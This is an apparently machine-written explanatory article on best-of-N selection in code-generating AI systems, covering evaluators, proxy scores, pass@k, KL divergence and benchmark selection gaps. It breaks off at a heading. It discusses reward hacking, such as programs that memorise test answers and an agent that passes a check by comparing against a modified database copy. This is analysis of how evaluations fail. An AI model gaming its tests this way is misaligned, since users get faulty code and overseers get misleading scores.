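# Best-of-N selection by an internal evaluator, and how generated software games its evaluation

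## Candidates, evaluators and the difference between a score and what it stands for

Best-of-N sampling gets a better output from a language model without changing the model. The system generates N outputs for one request, scores each one, and gives the user the one with the highest score. The method suits software well because a computer can run a program and check the result. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. The score comes from inside the system, and the user usually never sees it. It only approximates what the user wanted, and most of the method's problems start with that gap.

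### Why one prompt gives many outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. The system then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Suppose the task is to write a function that reads dates, and after the first line the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a token that starts splitting the date at its slashes and 0.3 to one that loads a calendar library. If two runs draw different tokens here, the resulting programs may end up with little in common, because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

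A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the system always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it chooses less probable ones more often. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their models did best at 0.2 when it had a single attempt at a programming problem and at 0.8 when it had a hundred. Many attempts call for a higher temperature because it makes the programs more varied, and near-copies of one program add little to the chance of solving the problem.

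Even at temperature 0, which should remove chance, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines' 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an openly available model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All the runs matched for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the next, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The outputs varied because the number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding then makes the sums differ very slightly, which occasionally changes which token has the highest probability.

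### The procedure

The model that produces the outputs is the generator. A candidate is one complete output, such as a whole program, that may or may not reach the user. The evaluator is whatever scores the candidates. In a coding system it may be a set of tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. It may also be a reward model, a second model whose developers have trained it, usually on human preferences, to turn an output into a number. Or it may be an AI judge, a language model that receives the candidates with an instruction to score or compare them. Systems can mix these. Best-of-N then takes three steps, which Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out as a short algorithm:

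1. Draw N candidates from the generator, all from the same prompt and each independently of the others.
2. Compute the evaluator's score for every candidate.
3. Serve the candidate with the highest score and discard the rest.

The third step is the selection rule, the procedure that turns a set of scored candidates into the one the user gets.

Best-of-N is also called "reranking" and "rejection sampling", but the second name has other meanings. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) treats all three terms as synonyms. In statistics, however, rejection sampling is an older technique with a different aim, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. It accepts each draw with a calculated probability so that the accepted draws follow a target distribution, and it may reject most draws, whereas best-of-N always returns exactly one. Lambert uses "rejection sampling"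 to mean selecting the top-scoring outputs and then training the model on them.

### A date parser

Suppose a user asks for a function that takes a date in the form 29/02/2024 and returns the day, month and year, or an error if no such day exists. The system generates four candidates. Its evaluator runs eight tests, worth one point each, and uses a reward model to award at most two more points for readability. Four tests use real dates, including 29/02/2024, and the other four use impossible ones: 31/04/2023, 29/02/2023, a day 0 and a month 13.

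| Candidate | What it does | Tests | Readability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Splits the text at the slashes and checks nothing | 4 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| B | Also checks that the month is 1 to 12 and the day 1 to 31 | 6 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| C | Knows the length of each month and adds a leap day in every fourth year | 8 | 1.7 | 9.7 |
| D | As C, but with the full leap-year rule | 8 | 1.4 | 9.4 |

The system serves C, which wrongly accepts 29/02/1900 as a real date. A century year has a leap day only if it is divisible by 400, so 2000 had one and 1900 did not. D correctly rejects the date. None of the eight tests involves a century year, so they don't detect this difference, and the evaluator chooses between the programs on readability. D's code is a little harder to read because it includes the extra rule.

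How much this matters depends on the user. Someone booking dental appointments will never notice, but a person cleaning up a register of births from 1900 may accept a date that did not exist.

### Proxy score, true quality and pass rates

The last column of the table is the proxy score, the number the evaluator gives as a stand-in for true quality, which is how well a candidate does what the user wanted. D has higher true quality than C, although C has the higher proxy score. Developers use proxies because judging whether an answer is helpful or accurate, as OpenAI explains, requires people to check it carefully, and that is too slow and expensive to do for every output.

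Researchers can't observe true quality directly either, so in experiments they measure it with something the selection rule never sees. For programs, this usually means splitting the tests into visible ones, which the generator or the selection rule can use, and held-out ones, which the researchers keep for final marking. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human readers and trained the proxy on its labels. This makes true quality easy to compute, but only by defining it as the gold-standard model's score. Any held-out measure, even human preferences, can still miss what people care about.

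Two percentages turn up constantly in work on generated code. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a single attempt solves. Oracle pass@N is the share for which at least one of N attempts is correct. The oracle is an imaginary selector that knows the answers in advance, and Chen and colleagues describe the measure in just those terms. To estimate it for one task they draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k samples includes at least one of the c:

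pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and the published figure is the average over all tasks. For the date parser, n is 4 and c is 1, since only D is correct. That gives 1/4 for pass@1, 1/2 for pass@2 and 1 for oracle pass@4. Best-of-4 with the evaluator above gets 0 on this task, which is worse than the 1/4 a random pick would get on average.

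The example shows why the two kinds of number need separate names, though one example can't show how often that happens. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into coverage, which is the same as oracle pass@N, and precision, which is how often a system can find the correct sample among those it has. Coverage is the upper limit on what selection can achieve. Brown and colleagues add that where tests can check every sample automatically, a gain in coverage directly becomes a gain in solved tasks. That holds on a benchmark where the same tests both select the sample and grade it, but a coding assistant at work has no such tests for a request unless somebody writes them.

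Pass@1 remains a standard yardstick, and *CodeForge-MA* (October 2026), a paper on training models to write code in several programming languages, uses it as the main measure. In all these definitions, "correct" means that a program passes the benchmark's hidden tests, so a program can count as correct and still be wrong, as with the date parser. Chen and colleagues' HumanEval benchmark has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) extended it with 80 times as many tests, and almost every measured pass rate fell because some programs that had counted as correct failed the added tests.

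### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general worry is older than language models. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* quotes both this version and Goodhart's own more careful one, in which observed statistical regularities "tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control.

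The careful version fits best-of-N rather well. Among the programs a generator happens to write, passing eight tests correlates with being correct. Serving the top scorer puts pressure on that statistical regularity. In the example, the score separates A and B from the better pair reasonably well but puts C and D in the wrong order, and only the order of C and D affects the user.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy score in ways that do not improve true quality, or that lower it. A blatant example would be a program that stores the eight test dates with their answers and can do nothing else. The term does not imply intent. Even C technically qualifies in a small way, because leaving out the century rule made its code easier to read, and it was selected for its readability.

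Overoptimisation is the stage at which further selection or training still raises the proxy score but lowers true quality, which can happen when N is large. Usage varies, and Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking, for methods that select among samples, as the start of this stage. Their definition concerns average quality as selection pressure increases, so a single bad choice like C would not meet it.

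### Reinforcement learning and KL divergence

Best-of-N uses an evaluator when the system answers, while reinforcement learning uses one earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, the evaluator gives each one a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make outputs like the well-rewarded ones more probable. After many rounds, the model writes differently even when it makes only one attempt. Best-of-N, as Lambert stresses, leaves the generator unchanged. Both methods can use the same evaluator, which makes it possible to compare them.

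Such a comparison needs some way to express how far each method has moved the outputs from what the original model would have written. Researchers use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) for this. It compares two probability distributions over outputs, a new one P and an old one Q:

KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over all outputs x, of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one, averaged over outputs drawn from the new distribution. It is measured in nats and is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

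Suppose a generator writes a correct date parser one time in four, and a filter lets through only the correct ones. Each surviving program is now four times as probable as before, so the KL divergence from the original distribution is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. A filter that let through only some equally common kind of wrong program would give the same value, because KL divergence measures how far the distribution moved, not whether it improved. The measure applies to best-of-N as well as to training, because selection changes the distribution of outputs that reach users even though the generator stays the same.

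### Early history

Three OpenAI papers established the method for language models in 2020 and 2021. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, but used best-of-N, with up to 2,048 candidates, as a simple though inefficient way to test how reliable an automatic score remains under optimisation. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, made selection the main method. For each school mathematics problem, they sampled 100 solutions from a "generator" and returned the one that a "verifier" rated most likely to be correct. *V-STaR* (2024), a later paper on training verifiers, calls this procedure best-of-k. The verifier had learned from solutions labelled only by their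 final answer, so flawed reasoning that reached the right number counted as correct. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, had a model research questions on the web, sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers, and kept the one a reward model ranked highest. They presented this as an alternative to reinforcement learning against the same reward model. It needs no additional training but uses more computation per answer.

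## How coding systems generate several programs and serve one

The verifiers of 2021 scored an answer from its text alone. A coding system can also run its candidates, and recent designs often combine the two methods. Tests remove or rank some of the programs, and a model chooses among the rest. The designs differ in who writes the tests and in whether anyone sees the candidates that aren't chosen.

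Developers usually report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports ("issues") from open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. For each issue, the system receives the report and the project's code and must produce a patch, a set of edits to that code. The benchmark then runs hidden tests on the patched project. These tests are good but not perfect. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI puts the remaining error rate at 5–10%, even though three software developers from a pool of 93 reviewed each task.

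### Anthropic's "high compute" scores

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it gave each model two scores on this benchmark. Without selection, Opus 4 solved 72.5% of the issues and Sonnet 4 solved 72.7%. In a "high compute" setting the figures rose to 79.4% and 80.2%. A methodology note at the end of the announcement gives the recipe:

1. The model makes several attempts at the issue in parallel.
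2. The system discards every patch that breaks the visible regression tests in the repository (the project's store of code).
3. An internal scoring model selects the best of the remaining patches.

Regression tests check that whatever worked before still works. The project's developers wrote them before anyone fixed the issue, so they seldom test the fix, and a patch that changes nothing would pass them all. The second step therefore removes patches that do damage, and the scoring model evaluates whether the surviving patches solve the problem. Anthropic likens this filter to the "rejection sampling" in Agentless, an earlier academic system, though the term already had several other meanings. Anthropic also states that the procedure used no hidden test information, which would have brought the results closer to oracle scores.

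The gains of 6.9 and 7.5 points amount to roughly 35 more issues resolved out of 500, or about a quarter of those the models had failed. That is a large gain for an unchanged model. But the note doesn't give the number of attempts, the oracle pass@N or the separate effect of each step, so readers can't tell whether the scoring model was very good at picking patches or just had many to choose from.

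Anthropic used the same three steps in September 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reporting a score of 77.2% averaged over ten trials and 82.0% with high compute. Two months later, it had mostly dropped the practice. The launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, gives no high-compute score for SWE-bench Verified, and its benchmark results are averages over five trials. A footnote mentions selection among parallel attempts only for the model's prominent result on a two-hour exam that Anthropic gives job applicants, where it scored higher than every human candidate so far.

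Averages remained the norm in 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that reviewed the document Anthropic published with the model in June. Coding results were again averaged over five trials by default. This averaging involves no selection and only gives a steadier estimate of pass@1. Single attempts now score far higher than selected attempts did in 2025. The high-compute figure may no longer be useful, because there is so little left to gain on the benchmark, which itself contains errors.

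### Recommending a winner and serving one

Anthropic used its recipe to produce benchmark scores, while Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, put something similar into a product. An agent is a model that works in many steps, reading files, running commands and changing code until it judges the task finished. In version 2.2, from late 2025, a user could give one task to several agents at once. When all the agents had finished, Cursor evaluated each solution, picked a winner and attached a comment explaining the choice. A staff member wrote on the company's forum that the evaluator analyses the logic of each solution and explores the codebase to confirm that the solution is correct. It does not specifically optimise for code size, style, architecture or cost.

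Cursor 3, released in spring 2026, made this a command. A user who types `/best-of-n sonnet, gpt, composer fix the flaky logout test` gets three attempts at the same repair, each by a different model in its own worktree, a separate working copy of the project. A parent agent then comments on the results, and the user can choose one or ask to merge several. Cursor's *Worktrees* documentation states that the command only compares runs and leaves the main copy of the project unchanged until the user picks one.

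Despite its name, the command isn't strictly best-of-N, because the candidates come from different generators and a person, who may ignore the commentary, makes the final choice. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool closer to the strict version, called TurboAgent, which sits between a coding assistant and the company that runs the model. For every request, TurboAgent obtains N responses, scores them and passes only the highest-scoring one to the assistant, which proceeds as if the model had answered once. A web page displays the scores, but the tool doesn't wait for anyone to review them.

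The difference matters most when the evaluator is wrong, as with the earlier date parser, where it preferred a program that accepts 29/02/1900. A user who sees that program next to its rival, with a note on how they differ, might notice the leap-year error, while a user who receives only the winner doesn't even learn that the candidates disagreed. How much a recommendation helps depends on whether people read the alternatives. For someone who always accepts the recommended run, the system in effect serves only the winner. One Cursor user complained on the forum that comparison is hard for a human reviewer because the agents sometimes choose wildly different file names and structures.

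### CodeMonkeys: tests that the model writes itself

Companies rarely publish how their selection stage works. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the selection stage of an academic system, including the cost of each part. Several of the researchers had also worked on *Large Language Monkeys*, and CodeMonkeys was their attempt to turn a high oracle pass@N into issues actually solved.

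The system first has to find the relevant code, because most of the projects are too large to fit in a model's context window. A cheap model reads every Python file outside the test folders and marks the ones relevant to the issue. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then ranks the marked files. The system does this once per issue and uses the result for all the candidates.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then produces ten pairs of an edit and a test. For each pair, it first writes the test, a short script that tries to reproduce the reported problem and should therefore signal an error on the unedited code. It then drafts the edit, runs the script on the code with and without the edit, and revises either one based on the results. The test and the edit each get at most eight rounds. The model must be able to revise the test too, because a faulty script may signal an error whatever the code does, and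 running it on both versions reveals this.

Selection begins with a vote, in which the system runs all ten scripts on each of the ten edits and counts how many scripts each edit passes. An edit will normally pass the script that the model wrote alongside it, so most of the information comes from the other nine. The three edits with the most passes go forward, with ties going to the shorter edit. Claude then writes a new test meant to tell these three apart and sees how each of them, and the unedited code, behaves under it. It then either writes another test or names the winner.

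Choosing at random among the ten edits would have solved 45.8% of SWE-bench Verified. The full procedure solved 57.4%, and an oracle would have reached 69.8%. The 12.4 points between the last two figures are the **selection gap**:

selection gap = oracle pass@N − share of tasks solved by the chosen candidates

The gap between the system's score and that of an oracle, which always picks a correct candidate if there is one, is the share of tasks on which the system had a correct candidate but served a wrong one. Here, selection improved on a random choice by just under half as much as the oracle would have.

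Ehrlich and colleagues also tried simpler selection rules on the same edits. Asking the model to choose directly among all ten did worse than the vote alone, but asking it to choose among the top three did better, and letting it write extra tests at that point did better still. So the model was more useful as a second stage than as a replacement for running code, at least with the models of that time.

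Selection accounted for only about 6% of the roughly $2,300 it cost to run the system on all 500 issues. Writing the edits and tests accounted for 79%.

In a second experiment, the team pooled CodeMonkeys' chosen edits with those of four leading entries on the benchmark's public ranking. For 80.8% of the issues, at least one of the five edits was correct. The selection stage, this time without the vote, chose a correct edit for 66.2% of the issues, compared with 62.8% for the best single entry and 60.9% for a random pick from the pool. With these better candidates, the selector closed only about a quarter of the gap between picking at random and choosing a correct edit whenever one was available.

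### LLM-as-a-Verifier: a finer score and fewer comparisons

CodeMonkeys relies on running code, while *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, from July 2026, tries to improve evaluation by a model that only reads. Each candidate is a trajectory, the full record of an agent's work on a task, including its commands and their output. The evaluator is an AI judge that needs no special training. Kwok and colleagues prefer to call it a "verifier" because of how they extract the score.

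An ordinary AI judge writes a number, say from 1 to 5, and the system takes that number as the score. This discards information, because the judge first assigns a probability to every possible score, as it does for any next token. Suppose that for program A it gives 0.6 to a score of 5 and 0.4 to a score of 4, and for program B it gives 0.9 and 0.1. If the system takes the most probable score, both programs get a 5. The expected score, which weights each possible score by its probability, is 4.6 for A and 4.9 for B.

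Ties are a real nuisance with long and complicated candidates. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, an ordinary judge tied on about 27% of the comparisons. Kwok and colleagues remove the ties by using the expected score, and then refine it in three ways. They use a scale with 20 levels, ask the model to score the same material several times, and split the question of whether a trajectory is correct into separate criteria. One criterion asks whether the agent met every requirement of the task, another whether the final output has the expected form, and a third whether the logs are free of signs of failure. The score of a trajectory is the average of all these readings:

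R = (1 / CK) × the sum, over C criteria, K repeats and G levels, of p(level) × value(level)

In the main experiments C is 3, K is 8 and G is 20, so each comparison takes 24 readings. The system needs the model's token probabilities, which several leading companies don't release. The team works around this by having the closed model write out its reasoning, which a second model with accessible probabilities then reads to supply the probabilities.

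One of their examples shows the uses and limits of the finer score. An agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In one attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared that output with the new query's. In the other, it stopped waiting and took its reference output from a copy of the database that it had made and added indexes to. The first attempt passed the hidden tests, and the second failed them.

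| Scoring method, 100 repetitions | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ordinary judge would have been right about 56 times in 100 if a coin toss had settled its ties, so the new method's 77 is a clear improvement. But the new method ranked the wrong attempt higher 23 times, which the ordinary judge never did. The new method always produces an order, even when the model has little basis for one.

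Across many pairs of trajectories from Terminal-Bench, each refinement added a few percentage points to the share in which the evaluator scored the correct trajectory higher. Moving from the coarsest scale to 20 levels raised this share from 73.1% to 77.5%, and moving from one reading to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Using a single criterion gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, while using all three together gave 78.3%, which still left more than one pair in five ordered wrongly.

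#### The pivot tournament

The model reads trajectories two at a time and scores both, so a candidate's score can depend on which other candidate appears beside it. The system therefore treats each reading as a match. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and turns the difference into a probability that candidate i is better than candidate j:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)))

If two candidates score 0.9 and 0.6, the first gets 0.57 of a win and the second gets 0.43. Scores can't differ by more than 1, so the higher-scoring candidate gets at most 0.73 of a win from any match, and one lopsided comparison can't decide the tournament.

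The obvious schedule is a round robin, in which every candidate meets every other. For N candidates that takes N(N − 1)/2 matches, which is 190 when N is 20, and the number grows with the square of N. The pivot tournament cuts this down in three rounds:

1. The system arranges the candidates in a random circle and compares each with its neighbours. This takes N matches. Every candidate appears once as the first trajectory in the prompt and once as the second, so on average a tendency to favour one position cancels out.
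2. The k candidates with the best average results become the pivots.
3. Every other candidate meets each pivot, and the pivots meet one another. The candidate with the highest average over all its matches wins.

Counting all the matches gives at most

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

For 20 candidates and 3 pivots, that is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 matches instead of 190. The actual total is slightly lower because the system doesn't repeat pairs that have already met in the circle. If k stays fixed, the total grows in proportion to Nk rather than N². Most of the skipped matches are between two weak candidates, whose order doesn't matter to the user.

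Kwok and colleagues tested this with 20 trajectories for each Terminal-Bench task. A single attempt solved 52.6% of the tasks. The tournament reached 65.8% with one pivot and 2,570 matches across the benchmark, and 66.2% with three pivots and 4,723 matches. The full round robin needed 13,111 matches and reached 67.4%, only 1.6 points more than the one-pivot tournament. With only three candidates, the circle already includes every possible pair, so the tournament saves no matches.

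On SWE-bench Verified, the candidates were one trajectory per issue from each of three models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored them. The three generators averaged 76.1%, the chosen patches scored 78.2% and an oracle would have scored 84.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8%, so selection gained 2.1 points over the average and 1.4 points, or seven issues, over the best single model. Selection helped more on Terminal-Bench, where choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the score from 83.1% to 86.5%, against an oracle score of 92.1%.

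### A weaker result with the same method

In *SWE-VERIFIER* (October 2026), Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues propose checking some of an agent's individual actions while it works, and they compare this method with LLM-as-a-Verifier. The comparison is valuable because people outside the team that developed LLM-as-a-Verifier carried it out. Zou and colleagues had the model MiniMax-M2.7 attempt every issue in SWE-bench Verified three times, then used the same model to choose among its attempts.

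A single attempt solved 75.47% of the issues on average. The chosen attempts solved 75.85%, and an oracle choosing among three would have solved 82.20%. The improvement of 0.38 points amounts to about two issues and is well within the ±1.40 that Zou and colleagues give for the unselected score. The procedure cost 3.5 times as much as a single attempt. Selection helped more when they repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores were 72.60% without selection, 74.30% with it and 80.60% for the oracle, and the procedure cost 4.19 times as much as a single attempt.

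The two teams' experiments differ in several ways. Kwok and colleagues drew their candidates from three companies' models, which probably fail on different issues and in more recognisable ways than three attempts by one model. They also used a separate model as evaluator, whereas a model that misread an issue while writing the patch may well misread it again while judging. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also judged its own work and still gained 1.70 points, so repeated misreading might explain MiniMax-M2.7's result but not the whole difference. No experiment here isolates any of these factors, and with gains of two to ten issues out of 500, chance may account for part of the difference.

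### What the selection gap measures

The table compares the published figures. "Recovered" in the last column is the share of the gap between the single-attempt score and the oracle score that selection closed.

| Experiment | Candidates | Single attempt | Chosen | Oracle | Selection gap | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMonkeys, own edits | 10 | 45.8 | 57.4 | 69.8 | 12.4 | 48% |
| CodeMonkeys, pooled entries | 5 | 60.9 | 66.2 | 80.8 | 14.6 | 27% |
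| Kwok and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 6.2 | 25% |
| Kwok and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | 5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 5.6 | 38% |
| Zou and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 75.47 | 75.85 | 82.20 | 6.35 | 6% |
| Zou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 72.60 | 74.30 | 80.60 | 6.30 | 21% |

Selection helped in every row but captured less than half of the possible gain. I would not rank the evaluators by this table, since the models, tasks and numbers of candidates all differ. A small gap can also occur when the candidates for many issues are all right or all wrong, since any selector does equally well on those issues.

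The oracle also slightly overstates how well an evaluator could do, because it selects patches using the hidden tests. When those tests are too lax and accept a faulty patch, an evaluator that rightly rejected it would add to the measured gap.

Even so, developers have good reason to try to close a gap of this kind, because it consists of tasks that the generator has already solved. One response is to generate more candidates, which can never lower oracle pass@N and can raise it very high. When Kwok and colleagues pooled the trajectories from the whole Terminal-Bench ranking, at least one was correct for 98.9% of the tasks. But more candidates don't guarantee that the system will serve a correct program more often. If a model fixes a particular issue one time in ten, the chance of having at least one correct patch is 27% with three attempts and 96% with thirty. Those thirty attempts will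 also include about 27 wrong patches on average, and the system serves a wrong one if the evaluator scores it above every correct one. Ehrlich and colleagues also warn that a larger pool can make selection harder.

The other response is to improve the evaluator, which looks inexpensive when selection accounts for 6% of the total cost. A better evaluator can raise the score without new candidates, and it also makes further candidates more worthwhile. The right improvement depends on the kind of error. Asking the model for eight readings instead of one averages out random variation but, as Kwok and colleagues note, leaves any bias unchanged. For example, if the evaluator regularly overrates patches with confident explanations, all eight readings will tend to overrate them, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong patch with a very confident explanation.

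## How strongly choosing the highest of N scores selects

How much a larger pool raises such a patch's chance of being selected depends on the number of candidates and on where the evaluator ranks the patch. The generator and the selection rule together act as a new generator whose probabilities are fairly easy to calculate.

### The best-of-N distribution

Take one program that the generator could write, and let p be the probability that a single attempt produces it. Let F be the share of the generator's output that scores below it, and assume for now that no two candidates tie. The program can turn up in any of the N places in the pool. It then wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, and because the candidates are independent, the chance of that is F^(N−1). So

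probability of serving the program = p × N × F^(N−1)

With 16 candidates, a program at the very top of the ranking becomes 16 times as likely as before. A program at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely, since 16 × 0.5^15 is 1/2,048. The break-even point is the 83rd percentile (F = 0.83), so best-of-16 makes every program outside the top 17% rarer.

If the generator often repeats itself, a pool may contain several copies of one program, and these tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive a version that allows for this:

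probability of serving the program = (share scoring the same or lower)^N − (share scoring lower)^N

The first term is the chance that no candidate scores higher than the program. The second removes the cases in which every candidate scores lower, because then the program isn't among them.

Suppose the generator writes each of the four date parsers from the earlier example a quarter of the time. C has the highest score although it lacks the full leap-year rule, and D, the only correct program, comes second.

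| Program, lowest score first | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 6.3% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| B | 25% | 18.8% | 5.9% | under 0.01% |
| D (correct) | 25% | 31.3% | 25.4% | 1.0% |
| C | 25% | 43.8% | 68.4% | 99.0% |

A second candidate helps D, mostly at the expense of A. With more candidates, C takes nearly everything.

### How many nats best-of-N applies

We can express the change as a single number by using each candidate's rank, the share of the generator's output that scores below it. The ranks of ordinary candidates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner's rank is below a given value u exactly when all N ranks are, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, N·u^(N−1), as *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) also shows. This is the multiplier from the first formula, with u in place of F.

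The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that multiplier over the outputs the system serves:

KL = log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u for winners)

For winners, the average of log u is −1/N, so

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's average rank | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.800 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.941 | 14.9% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 | 47.4% |
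| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | over 99.9% |

The winner's average rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, is N/(N + 1), which is also the chance that it outscores one fresh candidate. Beirami and colleagues explain this by imagining N + 1 draws, with N used for best-of-N and the other as the fresh candidate. The highest-scoring draw is among those N with probability N/(N + 1).

When N is large, the KL divergence of best-of-N is almost one nat below log N. OpenAI gives log N as a first guess because best-of-N roughly takes the top 1/N of the distribution, but the winner comes from the top 1/N only about 63% of the time. A system could take exactly the top quarter by sampling until a candidate reached the score that a quarter of candidates reach. This would take four attempts on average and have a divergence of 1.39 nats, the same as the earlier filter that passed one program in four, compared with 0.64 for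 best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues find that sampling to a threshold raises the score more for the same computation, while best-of-N raises it more per nat.

### Why the formula is an upper bound

Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is in general only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a generator has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence is largest when selection always returns the better output, and even then it is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula's value, however, grows without limit as N increases.

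*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) explains where the excess comes from. The formula measures how far the ranks have moved, and going from ranks to actual outputs can lose information but not add any. In the date parser example, C occupies all the ranks from 0.75 to 1, so moving the winner's rank from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the formula's value even though the user gets C either way. At N = 16, the true divergence is 1.33 nats, below the formula's bound of 1.84, and it can never exceed 1.39 at any N. Mroueh also shows that the bound is exact if scores vary continuously and each output has its own score.

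The formula is a good approximation when N times the probability of the served output is small. Whole programs usually meet this condition because the generator rarely writes the same one twice, but short answers often don't. When Beirami and colleagues gave an open model prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula's estimate was already far too high at about 20 candidates.

Tests produce another kind of tie, between different programs that pass the same number of tests. If a quarter of the generator's programs pass every test and the system chooses among those at random, the divergence again stops rising at 1.39 nats, no matter how large the pool is. Further candidates then add selection pressure only through the tie-breaker, which was readability in the date parser example. Reward models also give tied scores more often than one might expect. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive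 Best-of-N* (2026), only 6–40% of the scores in a pool were distinct on average because they were stored at low precision. These ties lower the winner's expected rank a little.

### From ranks to true quality

Everything so far concerns the proxy score. To bring in true quality, let Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates at rank u. The evaluator is useful to the extent that Q rises with u. The expected true quality of the served output, V(N), is then the average of Q over the ranks that winners have:

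V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, call this the quantile identity and credit the underlying set-up to Khalaf and colleagues. Q describes how the evaluator behaves on this generator's output and is the same for every N, which only determines how much each part of Q counts. For the date parser, Q is 1 between ranks 0.5 and 0.75, where D sits, and 0 everywhere else. The integral is therefore 0.75^N − 0.5^N, which gives D's row in the table above.

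The identity also lets researchers estimate both V(4) and V(16) without running best-of-N separately for each. They can score one pool of K candidates, measure the true quality of each, and calculate the chance that each would have the highest score in a random draw of N from the pool. For the candidate in place j, counting from the lowest score, that chance is C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), since the other N − 1 must all come from the j − 1 below it. One pool therefore gives an estimate for every N up to K, but not for larger N.

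### What one more candidate is worth

Adding a candidate to a pool of N changes the result only if the newcomer outscores the current winner. By symmetry this happens once in N + 1 times, so a 65th candidate makes no difference in 64 cases out of 65. The average effect on true quality is

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

Here dQ(u) is the change in true quality as the rank passes u. The weight in front of it is the probability that the current winner ranks below u, which is u^N, times the probability that the new candidate ranks above u, which is 1 − u. Adding up these weighted changes over all ranks gives the value of drawing the new candidate.

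In the date parser example, Q rises by 1 at rank 0.5, where the program changes from B to D, and falls by 1 at rank 0.75, where it changes from D to C. Adding a second candidate changes the chance of a correct program by 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.25, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. Adding a third changes it by 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.5625 × 0.25, a loss of 1.6 points. As N grows, the weight on the rise at 0.5 shrinks faster than the weight on the fall at 0.75, so the fall comes to outweigh the rise. Whether quality eventually falls in other cases depends on the shape of Q near the top rank.

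### Only the order of the scores matters

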